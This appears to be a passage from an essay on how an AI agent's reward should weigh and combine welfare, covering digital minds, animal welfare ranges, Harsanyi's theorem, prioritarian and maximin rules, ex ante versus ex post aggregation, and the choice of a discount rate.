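Shulman and Bostrom argue that software could make Nozick's case real. They assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious, and they call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. A digital mind might need little energy, feel pleasure without growing bored, or have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish this from having a higher moral status, which would make the same interest count for more. In the general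 formula for the reward, super-beneficiaries have a large u and beings of higher status have a large weight w. If f is a straight line, an agent would treat the two identically.

In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. That is 120 months of life instead of one, so an agent that counts units of welfare would choose the digital minds if a month were about as good for a digital mind as for a human. Equal weight per individual doesn't necessarily protect humans either. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income for everyone, including digital minds that copy themselves quickly. If each mind gets the same stipend, the stipend falls below what a human needs to survive. If payments are instead set so that each dollar does equal good wherever it goes, nearly all the money goes to the digital minds, because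 the money that supports a human for a day can support a digital mind for a year.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the original paper conflates one mind that outweighs a human with many minds that do so collectively. The distinction matters here because putting everyone's welfare on the same range prevents a single mind from dominating the total, but many minds together still could.

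The welfare that a fixed budget buys can also depend on the size of the minds. Suppose that a mind of size s costs an amount proportional to s and has welfare proportional to s^a. The budget then buys total welfare proportional to s^(a−1). If a is 0.5, minds a hundredth of human size yield ten times as much welfare for the same money as human-sized minds. If a is 2, one mind a hundred times human size yields a hundred times as much. Human size would be the best only by coincidence, which Shulman and Bostrom find somewhat unlikely. Giving each individual equal weight avoids having to know a, but it treats all minds as if a were zero, which favours the smallest minds that qualify. Shulman and Bostrom similarly object that under rules of equal say, a digital thermostat might get the same weight as a psychologically complex mind.

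"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (Shulman and Bostrom) recommends a compromise in which humans get 0.01% of resources and the rest goes to super-beneficiaries, digital minds that gain far more welfare from resources than humans do. On a total utilitarian view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, given the enormous wealth that digital minds could create. The compromise is attractive, but an agent that simply maximised total welfare would give the digital minds the last 0.01% too, because that would raise the total. The human share would have to be guaranteed separately from the welfare total.

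### Exact copies and fast minds

If every individual gets equal weight, a thousand identical copies of a contented program get a thousand shares. Counting units of welfare gives the same result if each copy's experience counts separately, because the copies then have a thousand times the welfare of one. The objection to equal weight per individual is that anyone who can afford enough copies can buy control. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who copied themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. That works for votes but not for measuring welfare, because if all thousand copies were in pain, each copy's pain would count for only a thousandth of a person's.

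Counting by the unit has a different problem, because it isn't clear how many minds there are. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or the same person running twice. If identical copies count once, a thousand of them count as one mind until each hears a different word, and then as a thousand. If they count separately, we need to know whether a computer that performs every calculation twice to catch errors contains two minds. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts AI systems by observable traits such as agency, personality and intelligence, and projects their numbers from their likely uses and trends in chip production. These traits help identify candidates for moral consideration, but they don't measure how much welfare each candidate has.

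When minds run at different speeds, the reward depends on which time the agent counts. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human ones, and perhaps millions. At a thousand times human speed, a mind experiences nearly six weeks in one clock hour. If the agent records one level of welfare per person per clock hour, six weeks of that mind's misery count as much as one hour of Ann's. Running a painful program faster would reduce the pain's contribution to the sum to almost nothing, though the mind would have exactly the same experience. Shulman and Bostrom therefore favour subjective time, or time as the mind experiences it, for measuring what a longer life is worth.

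There is another reason to give equal weight to each unit of experienced welfare if, as they report, doubling a mind's speed takes roughly double the hardware over a wide range. The same machines can then run a thousand minds at human speed or one mind a thousand times faster. Both arrangements produce a thousand years of experience per calendar year, but equal weight per individual gives the first a thousand times the weight of the second. Equal weight per unit of experienced welfare treats them alike. However, it also lets one fast mind's mild discomfort outweigh a human emergency in the same hour, and we may not know how to measure subjective speed in a mind very unlike ours.

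### Animals

Researchers have tried hardest to find exchange rates for animals. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published estimates of the welfare ranges of eleven farmed species. A welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states an individual can be in at a given time. The human range is set to 1, and for humans "best" means the average welfare of an average person in full health. Here are the estimates for six of the species.

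| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The researchers assumed hedonism and that equal amounts of welfare count equally whoever has them. Since nobody can measure the intensity of a chicken's pleasure, they asked what pleasure and pain might be for, such as learning or comparing options. They then searched the literature for more than a hundred traits that might indicate these functions and combined the results in several models. Finally, they adjusted for the probability that each species is sentient and for how fast it may experience time. They estimated this speed from the rate at which a flickering light begins to look steady, but discounted the adjustment because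 they gave only about a 40% chance that this rate roughly tracks subjective time. The figure for shrimp therefore combines doubt about whether shrimp feel anything with a guess about how much they feel. That figure rose to about 0.27 in the project's 2024 book.

The ranges are meant for comparing particular benefits, so a median estimate of 0.332 for chickens doesn't mean that three chickens equal one person. The ranges describe moments, and lifetime capacity also depends on lifespan. An animal with a range of 0.5 that lives for 10 years has a sixteenth of the lifetime capacity of a human who lives for 80. To compare a particular benefit, suppose that leaving a cage takes a chicken from halfway down the negative part of its range to a quarter of the way down, and that ranges are symmetrical around zero. At the median estimate, a year of this improvement is worth 0.083 of a healthy human year,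 so about twelve chickens would need to receive it for a year to match one healthy human year. At the 5th percentile it takes 2,000 chickens, and at the 95th about five. The result also depends on where zero falls within the range. A chicken whose welfare runs from −9 to 1 has the same range as one that runs from −5 to 5, but the same relative improvement is worth 2.25 units to the first and 1.25 to the second.

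Other methods give very different results. Dusel and Wieck (2025), who reviewed ways of including animals in economic analysis, list estimates for chickens from about 0.000003 of human capacity for welfare to the median of 0.332. The lowest comes from counting neurons and assuming a particular relationship between neuron count and welfare. Counting traits is also flawed, because a solitary animal doesn't necessarily suffer from lacking social emotions, and a dog might regard the human sense of smell as a serious deficit. Because the estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred thousand, an agent's treatment of chickens would depend almost entirely on which method its designers chose. Fischer, who led the project, concludes in *New Open Access Book* that many farmed animals can probably feel pains not much less intense than the worst human ones. It seems safer to rely on this broad conclusion.

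Some philosophers would give every animal the same welfare range. Tatjana Višak argues that having one's preferences satisfied means the same thing for any species, and that only the content of the preferences differs. A chapter of *Weighing animal welfare* (2024), which Fischer edited, argues against this view. With equal ranges, we wouldn't have to estimate a range for each species, but a silkworm's best and worst moments would count as much as a human's. Equal ranges can also hide suffering. Dusel and Wieck point out that if we base the scale for dairy cows on today's high-yielding breeds, a cow may score well even though a more robust breed would live much better.

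Counting by the unit can still let the smallest creatures dominate the total if there are enough of them. *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants* argues that, under the assumptions behind Rethink Priorities' main estimates, effects on microorganisms would far exceed those on humans and farmed animals. It reports that Fischer doesn't think the method applies to silkworms or anything equally simple or simpler. That is a sensible limit on the evidence, but an agent that adds up welfare would still need a number for those creatures, and leaving them out sets that number to zero.

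## Adding welfare up or favouring the worst off

Even if designers have put everyone's welfare on one scale, and nothing the agent does will change who exists, they still have to decide how to combine the numbers. Adding them seems so natural that the early utilitarians hardly defended it. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, notes that Bentham told readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone affected, but gave no argument for summing. Harsanyi gave one in 1955, and it is still the best reason to build an agent that adds welfare.

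### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which give each possible outcome a probability, and relies on the expected-utility axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. These require a ranking to cover every pair of lotteries and contain no cycles. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, must not change their order. No outcome may be so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. Anyone who satisfies the axioms chooses as if they assigned each outcome a number, its utility, and maximised expected utility.

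Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem for a "social observer". With an agent in the observer's place, the conditions are:

1. Every person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms.
2. The agent's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the agent. If somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the agent prefers the first. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

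Now take any utility functions U_1, …, U_n that represent the people's preferences in the expected-utility form, and any such function W for the agent. There are then positive weights a_1, …, a_n and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + a_2U_2(p) + … + a_nU_n(p) + b

An example with two people shows why. Suppose one outcome gives Ana and Ben nothing, a second gives Ana a prize and a third gives Ben a prize. We can set their utilities, with Ana's first, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose the agent's utilities for the three outcomes are 0, 2 and 1. What utility must it then assign to a picnic that Ana values at 0.5 and Ben at 0.3?

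Consider a lottery with a 50% chance of Ana's prize, a 30% chance of Ben's and a 20% chance of nothing. Its expected utility is 0.5 for Ana and 0.3 for Ben, so both are indifferent between the lottery and the picnic. The agent must then be indifferent too, by the third condition. By the second, the lottery's utility for the agent is 0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.3, so the picnic's is also 1.3. The same steps give any outcome (x, y) the utility 2x + y. For an outcome such as (0.9, 0.8), the chances would add up to more than 1, but we can mix the outcome half and half with nothing, work out the mixture's utility and double it. The weights 2 and 1 are the agent's utilities for the two prizes. Both must be positive, because each person prefers their own prize to nothing while the other is indifferent.

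The proof takes for granted that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and the theorem can fail when people's beliefs or discount rates differ.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the result to a single powerful AI. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) According to the post, an AI that combines people's utilities in any way other than adding them can make a choice that everyone opposes. It particularly warns against adding a term for equality. The warning is correct for an agent that satisfies the expected-utility axioms, and an example below shows such a choice. It is less clear whether this is a decisive reason to add utilities.

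### What the theorem leaves open

In the example, Ana counts twice as much as Ben. The theorem allows this, and weights of a million to one would also satisfy all three conditions. Requiring equal weights doesn't help until the utility scales are fixed, because rescaling Ana's utility changes her weight but not the agent's choices. If two people have identical preferences, even fixing the scales doesn't determine their weights, because the agent's choices depend only on the sum of their weights.

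Harsanyi recognised in 1955 that different observers would arrive at different weights. He later proposed choosing the utility scales so that the weights are equal. Mongin and Pivato reply that no assumption of his theorem justifies this, and they regret that he abandoned his earlier view.

### Do the utilities measure welfare?

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which John Weymark later made precise. Suppose Cora is indifferent between a sure $250 and a coin flip for $1,000 or nothing. If her utility is 0 for nothing and 1 for $1,000, it must be 0.5 for $250. Her choices between gambles are consistent with $250 doing her half as much good as $1,000, but also with it doing her only a quarter as much good and her dislike of risk accounting for the rest.

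In the second story, Cora's utility is the square root of her welfare. If everyone is like her, Harsanyi's sum of utilities is a sum of square roots of welfare, which favours people who are badly off. His theorem, which seemed to support simply adding up welfare, would then support one of the main rivals to that rule.

Harsanyi replied that Sen's objection was only about words, and that if we agree to maximise a weighted sum of these utilities, there is little point in refusing to call them welfare. Greaves defends him more carefully, arguing that before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but words like "well-being" did not pick out one exact numerical scale. Utilities based on gambles offer a way to make the word precise, so there was no earlier, exact quantity for Harsanyi to confuse them with. Greaves calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup".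 Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, concedes that the philosophers John Broome and Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of expected-utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he still rejects their proposal for meeting Sen's objection. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position, holding that the critics have shown only that the utilities might fail to measure welfare, not that they do, and that further axioms, if we accept them, can establish that the utilities measure it.

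Greaves may well be right about the word, but a designer has to put particular numbers into a reward, and the theorem supports adding only numbers that predict choices between gambles. It doesn't support adding survey scores for happiness. It also doesn't support averaging the ratings in Hibbard's design, because the modelled people state a number between 0 and 1 and never choose between gambles. Hibbard accepts that there is no rigorous basis for adding such ratings, but sees no alternative to combining them somehow, since an agent serving only one person's values would make that person a dictator.

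Even if we accept Sen's objection and assume only that each person's utility rises with their welfare, the agent still maximises a sum with one term per person. Each term is some increasing function of that person's welfare, so the sum is close to the general reward formula with its function f. The theorem then does not determine the shape of f or the weights.

### A fair chance for Ben

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second condition, which applies the axioms to the agent itself. Suppose the agent has one indivisible prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it.

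| Plan | Heads: Ana, Ben | Tails: Ana, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Flip a coin for it | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

Suppose an agent can give a prize worth 1 unit of welfare to Ben, give it to someone else, or flip a coin to decide. Total expected welfare is 1 in every case, so an agent that adds welfare is indifferent. Diamond thought flipping the coin was clearly better than giving the prize to the other person outright, because it gives Ben a fair chance. But an agent that follows the axioms of expected utility can't be indifferent about who gets the prize and still prefer to flip a coin for it.

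Harsanyi had two replies. The first was that social choices should meet ordinary standards of rationality, but Sen pointed out that the argument was about what those standards are. The second was that Ben has already had his chance. Before any of us knew who we would be, we faced a "great lottery of life" in which both plans offered a 50% chance of the prize. Simon Grant and colleagues answered in 2010 that an observer may treat a lottery over who one is differently from a lottery over what happens. Their position seems stronger, because Ben can win a real coin toss, whereas the lottery of life is only a way of thinking about impartiality.

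A better defence of the axioms describes the outcomes more fully. If losing a fair draw is less bad for Ben than being passed over, his score when he loses the toss is above 0, and an agent that adds up welfare will flip the coin. This requires somebody to put a number on having had a chance, and the agent's reward must depend on whether a draw took place. Without a record of the draw, an agent that prefers flipping to a definite award will again face a choice between giving the prize to a known winner and flipping once the coin lands, so it will keep flipping and never award the prize.

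People may want a coin flip to avoid a fight as well as to be fair. A commenter on the forum post describes two parties, one wanting the universe turned into paperclips and the other into staples, who would each have a 30% chance of winning a fight for control. Handing the universe to either one would leave the other worse off than fighting. A 50–50 lottery makes both better off than fighting, but an agent that satisfies the axioms can't rank it above both of the certain outcomes. Another participant suggests flipping the coin once to decide which of two utility functions to build into the AI. The AI would then satisfy the axioms, but, as the first commenter replies, its values still wouldn't include the parties' joint preference for the coin.

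### Extra weight for the worse off

A more common complaint is that the sum ignores who gets the welfare. If two people have welfare of 0.1 and 0.6, and the agent can raise the first by 0.1 or the second by 0.2, maximising the sum means helping the second, who is already better off.

| Rule | Help the first: 0.2, 0.6 | Help the second: 0.1, 0.8 | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.9 | The second |
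| Sum of square roots | 1.222 | 1.211 | The first |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.1 | The first |

The square-root rule is an example of a prioritarian rule. It ranks outcomes by

f(w_1) + f(w_2) + … + f(w_n)

where w_i is the welfare of person i and f is strictly increasing and strictly concave, so that its graph always rises but gets steadily less steep. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) describe this as the usual way to represent the view. Here the smaller gain adds 0.131 to the total and the larger one adds 0.120. The preference has a limit, since the agent would switch to the second person if their gain were above about 0.22.

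Prioritarianism is therefore a family of rules that can rank the same options differently. In a 1991 lecture, Parfit discussed an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagined choosing between moving to a city, where his sick child could get treatment, and moving to a suburb, where his healthy child would flourish. Parfit gave the healthy and sick child welfare levels of 20 and 10 in the city, and 25 and 9 in the suburb. The sum favours the suburb by 34 to 30. Whether a prioritarian rule favours the city depends on f. The square root still favours the suburb, by 8 to 7.63, and so does the logarithm. The function f(w) = −1/w, which curves much more sharply, favours the city by −0.150 to −0.151.

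Why use a sum of curves at all? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives three properties that, together with some basic conditions such as treating people alike, only prioritarian rules have:

- Moving a fixed amount of welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions by more than the original gap, is an improvement. The sum is indifferent to such transfers.
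- The ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on how well off the unaffected people are.
- If one outcome is better than another, small enough changes in people's welfare don't reverse this.

The second property, separability, is particularly useful to an agent that serves billions of people. Some rules that favour the worse off lack it, such as one that gives the lowest welfare level a weight of 3, the middle level 2 and the highest 1. Suppose a change would move Able from 50 to 54 and Baker from 100 to 90, without affecting a third person, Rick. If Rick is at 70, the change raises the weighted total from 390 to 392. If he is at 10, it lowers the total from 230 to 228. The agent would have to find out Rick's welfare level before deciding what to do for the other two, even if he lived on another planet.

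The prioritarian rule also requires knowing where zero lies on the scale, which makes no difference to choices based on a sum over a fixed population. Suppose 0.5 is added to everyone's score, so that the two people start at 0.6 and 1.1. Under the square-root rule, helping the first now adds 0.062 and helping the second adds 0.091, so the agent switches to helping the second although nobody's gain has changed. Hibbard's design requires only that each rating lie between 0 and 1, so who counts as badly off depends partly on which part of that range each modelled person uses.

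### The worst-off person alone

Rawls argued for maximin, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off individual alone, by imagining people who don't know their own place in society. Harsanyi had already used a similar thought experiment to argue for maximising average welfare. If you have an equal chance of being anyone and maximise your expected utility, you choose the outcome with the highest average. In the example above, you would help the second person, because the average is then 0.45 instead of 0.40. Rawls denied that people in such ignorance should use probabilities at all, and thought they should guard against the worst position. But someone who rejects equal chances doesn't have to accept maximin, and Mongin and Pivato describe several rules that lie between the two.

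Maximin ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person. It therefore counts (0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.8) as equally good, and the agent has no reason to help the second person even when doing so would not make the first worse off. Leximin fixes this flaw by comparing the worst-off people first and, if they are equally well off, comparing the second-worst-off, and so on.

But leximin keeps maximin's extreme priority for the worst off. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darsh and everyone in a large group have the same serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets headaches. One pill can either cure the whole group of the illness or stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse. Under leximin, Darsh should get the pill, even if the group has thousands of members.

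If welfare can vary continuously, leximin's ranking also can't be reproduced by a reward that gives each outcome a single number. Each possible welfare level of the worst-off person would need its own separate interval of numbers to rank outcomes by the welfare of the people above, and there are more levels than there can be separate intervals. A designer could approximate leximin by rounding welfare to a finite number of levels or by using a very sharply curved f.

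### Before or after chance

When outcomes are uncertain, a designer who uses a curved f must also decide when to apply it. An ex post rule applies f to people's welfare in each possible outcome and then takes the expected value. An ex ante rule first calculates each person's expected welfare and then applies f. The order makes no difference if f is a straight line, but it does in an example from Mongin and Pivato that uses a fair coin and the square root as f. The names of the plans are not from their example.

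| Plan | Heads: Ana, Ben | Tails: Ana, Ben | Expected welfare, each | Ex post score | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 9, 81 | 81, 9 | 45 | 12 | 13.42 |
| Narrow | 25, 64 | 64, 25 | 44.5 | 13 | 13.34 |

The ex post agent chooses the narrow plan, although both Ana and Ben expect more from the wide one. This is the kind of choice the forum post warned about, one that everyone affected opposes. Because the ex post agent obeys the expected-utility axioms, Harsanyi's theorem implies that it must violate the Pareto principle in some cases.

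The ex ante agent picks the wide plan, in line with everyone's expected welfare. Suppose it learns how the coin landed while it can still switch. Whichever side came up, one person now faces 9 and the other 81, so under its own rule it should switch to the narrow plan. If the agent knows it would switch after either result, it is strange for it not to switch now. The Stanford Encyclopedia shows that every prioritarian rule must either sometimes go against everybody's expected welfare or sometimes reject a plan that it would rank higher however the uncertainty turned out.

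The legal scholars Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico prefer the ex post version. It typically does more to prevent disasters that put everyone at slight risk but will strike a few people terribly. For example, suppose one of a hundred people, chosen at random, will fall from 0.81 to 0 unless everyone accepts 0.80 to prevent it. Without protection, each person's expected welfare is 0.8019, so the ex ante agent leaves the risk in place. The ex post agent compares 99 × √0.81 = 89.1 without protection to 100 × √0.8 ≈ 89.4 with it, and chooses to protect everyone. Knowing that somebody will be ruined, even if we don't yet know who, seems a good reason to side with the ex post agent here.

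The ex post agent's caution is harder to defend when everybody shares the same luck. If Ana and Ben can have either a sure 44 each or a coin flip that gives both of them 81 or both of them 9, the agent takes the sure 44, even though each expects 45 from the flip and it can't leave one worse off than the other. A third rule avoids this by finding, for each outcome, the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then taking the expected value of those levels. In the shared flip the levels are 81 and 9, so an agent using this rule accepts the flip. In the earlier example it still picks the narrow plan, which scores 42.25 against 36. The drawback is that, under risk, the agent may need to know about people whom its choice doesn't affect.

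Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where an agent receives a list of rewards instead of one, draw the same distinction. If each item on the list is one person's welfare, adding over time gives a total for each person. The ex ante rule applies f to the expected totals, which these researchers call scalarised expected returns. The ex post rule applies f to the totals and then takes the expected value, which they call expected scalarised returns. The two rules require different policies. The ex ante rule may require a policy that randomises, much as Diamond wanted. Under the ex post rule, the policy may need to depend on how much each person has already received, because that determines how much a further gain to them counts.

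The general formula for the reward applies f earlier still, at every time step. This keeps the problem simple for the agent, but it gives priority to whoever is badly off at the moment, even if their life as a whole is going well. If heads and tails in the table stand for two successive years, Ana and Ben each get an undiscounted total of 90 under the wide plan and 89 under the narrow one. An agent that applies the square root every year still picks the narrow plan, by 26 to 24.

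Hibbard's formula treats two kinds of uncertainty differently. If the model of Ana gives the same future several possible ratings, the agent averages them before applying f. If the agent doesn't know which future will occur, it applies f first and averages afterwards. His rule is therefore ex post with respect to what will happen in the world, and the agent can choose a plan from which everyone expects a lower rating than from another available plan.

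### Why Hibbard gave up the minimum

In his book, Hibbard tries an average of people's welfare, then the minimum, and settles on an average of f(u). He drops the minimum partly because, he observes, mature democracies give extra help to their poorest citizens, but even the most progressive ones help other citizens too. The minimum also causes technical problems when the population includes the dead or people whom nothing can satisfy.

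Suppose the agent serves a hundred people. Zoe rates nearly every future at 0.02, but if the agent gives her all its resources, she rates the result at 0.021. The other 99 are at 0.5, and the same resources would raise them all to 0.9. A maximin agent devotes everything to Zoe. A leximin agent does the same, because the others' ratings count only when Zoe's is exactly tied between options. If Zoe instead rates every future at 0.02, a leximin agent chooses by the rating of the next worst-off person, but a maximin agent has no reason to help anyone, as long as nobody falls below her.

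Zoe might have the lowest rating without being miserable, because she might be exaggerating or the agent's model of her might be wrong. Hibbard hopes that averaging over many people will filter out inconsistencies in how individuals assign values. Taking the minimum instead amplifies errors, because the lowest rating among billions of learned models is quite likely to contain a large error, and the agent would organise the world around that rating.

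Hibbard points out that under an average, a person who gives every future the same rating has no effect on the agent's choices. This remains true after he adds f. If f is the square root, raising Zoe from 0.02 to 0.021 adds 0.0035 to the total, while raising one of the others from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.24. Zoe still gets extra weight, but no longer all of it. Hibbard compares f to progressive taxation and means-tested welfare programmes.

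Hibbard doesn't say which f to use, only that it must rise ever more slowly, stay between 0 and 1, and be twice differentiable, which means roughly that its slope changes smoothly. The last condition matters because it rules out the square root, whose slope becomes infinite at 0. Under the square root, raising someone from 0 to 0.0001 counts as much as raising someone else from 0.25 to 0.2601, a gain about a hundred times as large. Even smaller gains at the bottom would count for still more relative to their size, and part of the maximin problem would return. A curve such as f(u) = log₁₀(1 + 9u) meets all of Hibbard's conditions. Its slope at 0 is ten times its slope at 1, so no one's gain counts more than ten times as much as an equal gain to anyone else.

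A limit like this keeps the agent from sacrificing many people's welfare for Zoe's, but it also lets small gains to many people outweigh relief for someone in agony. With the same f, an agent would rather raise a million people from 0.9 to 0.90001 than lift one person from 0 to 1. A steeper curve only increases the number of people needed to outweigh that one person. Maximin and leximin never make that trade because they give absolute priority to the worst off, which is also why they give everything to Zoe.

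## What a discount rate does and what could justify one

After designers decide how to weigh Ana's gain against Ben's, they still have to choose the discount factor γ. Hibbard asks only for a γ close to 1, but 0.97 and 0.999 both meet that condition and produce very different agents.

| Yearly γ | Horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Weight halves every | Weight 100 years ahead | Weight 1,000 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
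| 0.97 | 33 years | 23 years | 4.8% | 6 in 100 trillion |
| 0.99 | 100 years | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 years | 693 years | 90% | 37% |

The weight of a future year also equals the share of the total weight in that year and all later years. At γ = 0.97, about 95% of the total therefore falls within the next hundred years.

Economists usually quote a yearly discount rate instead of a factor. A rate of 1% divides the weight by 1.01 each year, which makes γ about 0.99. Over 1,500 years, it divides the weight by about three million, so the welfare of a million people living then counts less than a third as much as one person's today. An agent with this rate would spare one person a bad year now rather than spare a million people equally bad years 1,500 years from now.

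Because γ applies per step, speeding up an agent makes it less patient. If engineers have it act once a day instead of once a year but leave γ at 0.99, the weight of welfare a year away falls from 99% to about 2.6%. To keep the agent as patient as before, they would have to raise γ to about 0.99997, the 365th root of 0.99.

People discount the future for four different reasons. They may think welfare matters less simply because it comes later, which is called pure time preference. They may also doubt that the future will arrive, expect future people to be richer, or want to avoid infinite sums. These reasons support different rates, and some don't support discounting welfare at all.

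### Richer people and the Ramsey formula

When economists discount, they usually discount goods or money. Their standard formula, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, is

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly discount rate for goods, δ is the rate of pure time preference and g is the yearly growth in consumption per person. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much welfare from an extra pound, and if η is 2, they get a quarter as much. At 2% growth, consumption doubles in 35 years, so with η at 1 an extra pound will then do half as much good as it does now. Discounting pounds at 2% a year for 35 years also halves their value, which is why ηg appears in the formula.

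Until recently, HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the British government's manual for appraising public projects, used a discount rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5% + 1 × 2% and a further 1% for catastrophic and systemic risk. In their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended δ = 0.5%, η = 1.25 and g = 1.5%, which give 2.375%. They then subtracted 0.5% for possible rare economic disasters, because extra goods would be especially valuable to people whom a disaster had made poor. After comparing the resulting 1.875% with bond yields, surveys and other countries' guidance, they settled on 2% and added 1% for the risk of a typical project. The government has since cut its headline rate to 3%, according to the University of York (2026).

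The wealth term can also be negative. In *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) point out that unmanaged climate change could make future generations very poor. If consumption shrank by 1% a year, the review's δ and η would give a discount rate of 0.5% − 1.25% = −0.75%, and a pound would count for more the later it arrived.

None of this is a reason to discount welfare. The wealth term is there because a pound does less good for a richer person, but a unit of welfare is the same size whoever has it. Suppose an agent can add one unit of welfare to someone's life a century from now. At a δ of 0.5%, that unit keeps 61% of its weight. At the full 2.375%, it would keep only 10%, because the agent would be counting growing wealth twice, once when it converted goods into welfare and again in γ. Hibbard's comparison with interest on money makes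 this mistake easy to make. If future people have higher welfare, not just more goods, a prioritarian f already gives their gains less weight.

The Treasury's old rules used similar reasoning to discount health at 1.5% instead of 3.5%, on the grounds that the wealth term doesn't apply to it. Freeman and Groom prefer to convert health into money and discount it at the standard rate. But if the price put on health rises by about 2% a year, as the old guidance assumed, the two methods give much the same result.

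### The case against pure time preference

The remaining term is δ. In 1928 Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination, although he went on to discount them in the same paper. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had already argued that, from a universal point of view, when someone lives can't affect the value of their happiness. At 2% a year, a life that starts 35 years from now counts half as much as an identical life that starts today, which Chichilnisky and colleagues describe as discriminating by date of birth.

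Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen compared distance in time with distance in space. Nobody thinks that suffering matters less by some percentage for every mile between us and the sufferer. They argued that each of the usual reasons for a discount rate is about something else, such as wealth or uncertainty, that correlates only roughly with time. An agent's designers can include wealth and uncertainty directly in its model of the world. A fixed percentage per year would be inaccurate for both whenever growth or risk changed.

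People are impatient, and in experiments with short delays they discount at around 30% a year. Freeman and Groom set this evidence aside because it mostly concerns small private payments over hours, days or months, whereas a government acts for many people over generations. Ana's impatience may be a reason to let her enjoy things early in her own life, but it hardly justifies counting someone else's life for less because it starts later.

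### Special concern for those near us

The best ethical defence of δ rejects Sidgwick's universal point of view. The economist Kenneth Arrow quoted Rabbi Hillel's question, "If I am not for myself, then who is for me?" If parents may favour their own children over strangers, perhaps a generation may favour itself and its children over people in the distant future. One philosopher surveyed about discounting for *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, 2023) replied that such partiality is acceptable and in many contexts even required.

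This may justify some discounting, but not a constant γ. At γ = 0.99, people living 500 years from now count 2.7 times as much as those living 600 years from now, although both groups are equally strangers to us. The philosopher in the survey suggested a rate that falls to zero over a few generations, which fits the argument much better. But an agent with such a rate may plan to help the people of 2200 at the expense of those in 2150, and then abandon the plan in 2150, when those people are the ones nearby.

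Parfit and Cowen also replied that we may be free to give our own children benefits that we don't give to strangers, but it doesn't follow that we may inflict serious harm on strangers. An agent that maximises a discounted sum doesn't distinguish between withholding benefits from strangers and harming them.

It is also unclear whose partiality the agent should have. A machine has no children, so it could only adopt the partiality of the people it serves. Their savings may be a poor guide to how much they care about the future. Freeman and Groom describe a model by Frikk Nesje in which people also care about other families' descendants. When one family saves for its children, everyone who cares about those children benefits, but the family ignores this benefit and so saves too little. In Nesje's example, if people's concern for the next generation is 10–20% stronger than their saving suggests,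 the efficient discount rate is about 20–40% lower.

### Excessive demands on the present

Arrow worried mainly that, without pure time preference, people alive now would be morally required to sacrifice too much. Suppose they can give up one unit of welfare to create 0.01 units a year forever. Without discounting, the total gain exceeds the loss after a century and then grows without limit. An agent that adds up welfare would keep making this trade for as long as it is available and present people have anything left to give. At γ = 0.99, the future gains are worth 0.99 units today, so the agent narrowly declines.

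This is a serious objection to an undiscounted sum, though two things may weaken it. If the sacrifices make future people much better off than present ones, a curved f gives less weight to further gains for them. The gains may also end, since humanity may not last forever. But the sum could still demand unreasonable sacrifices.

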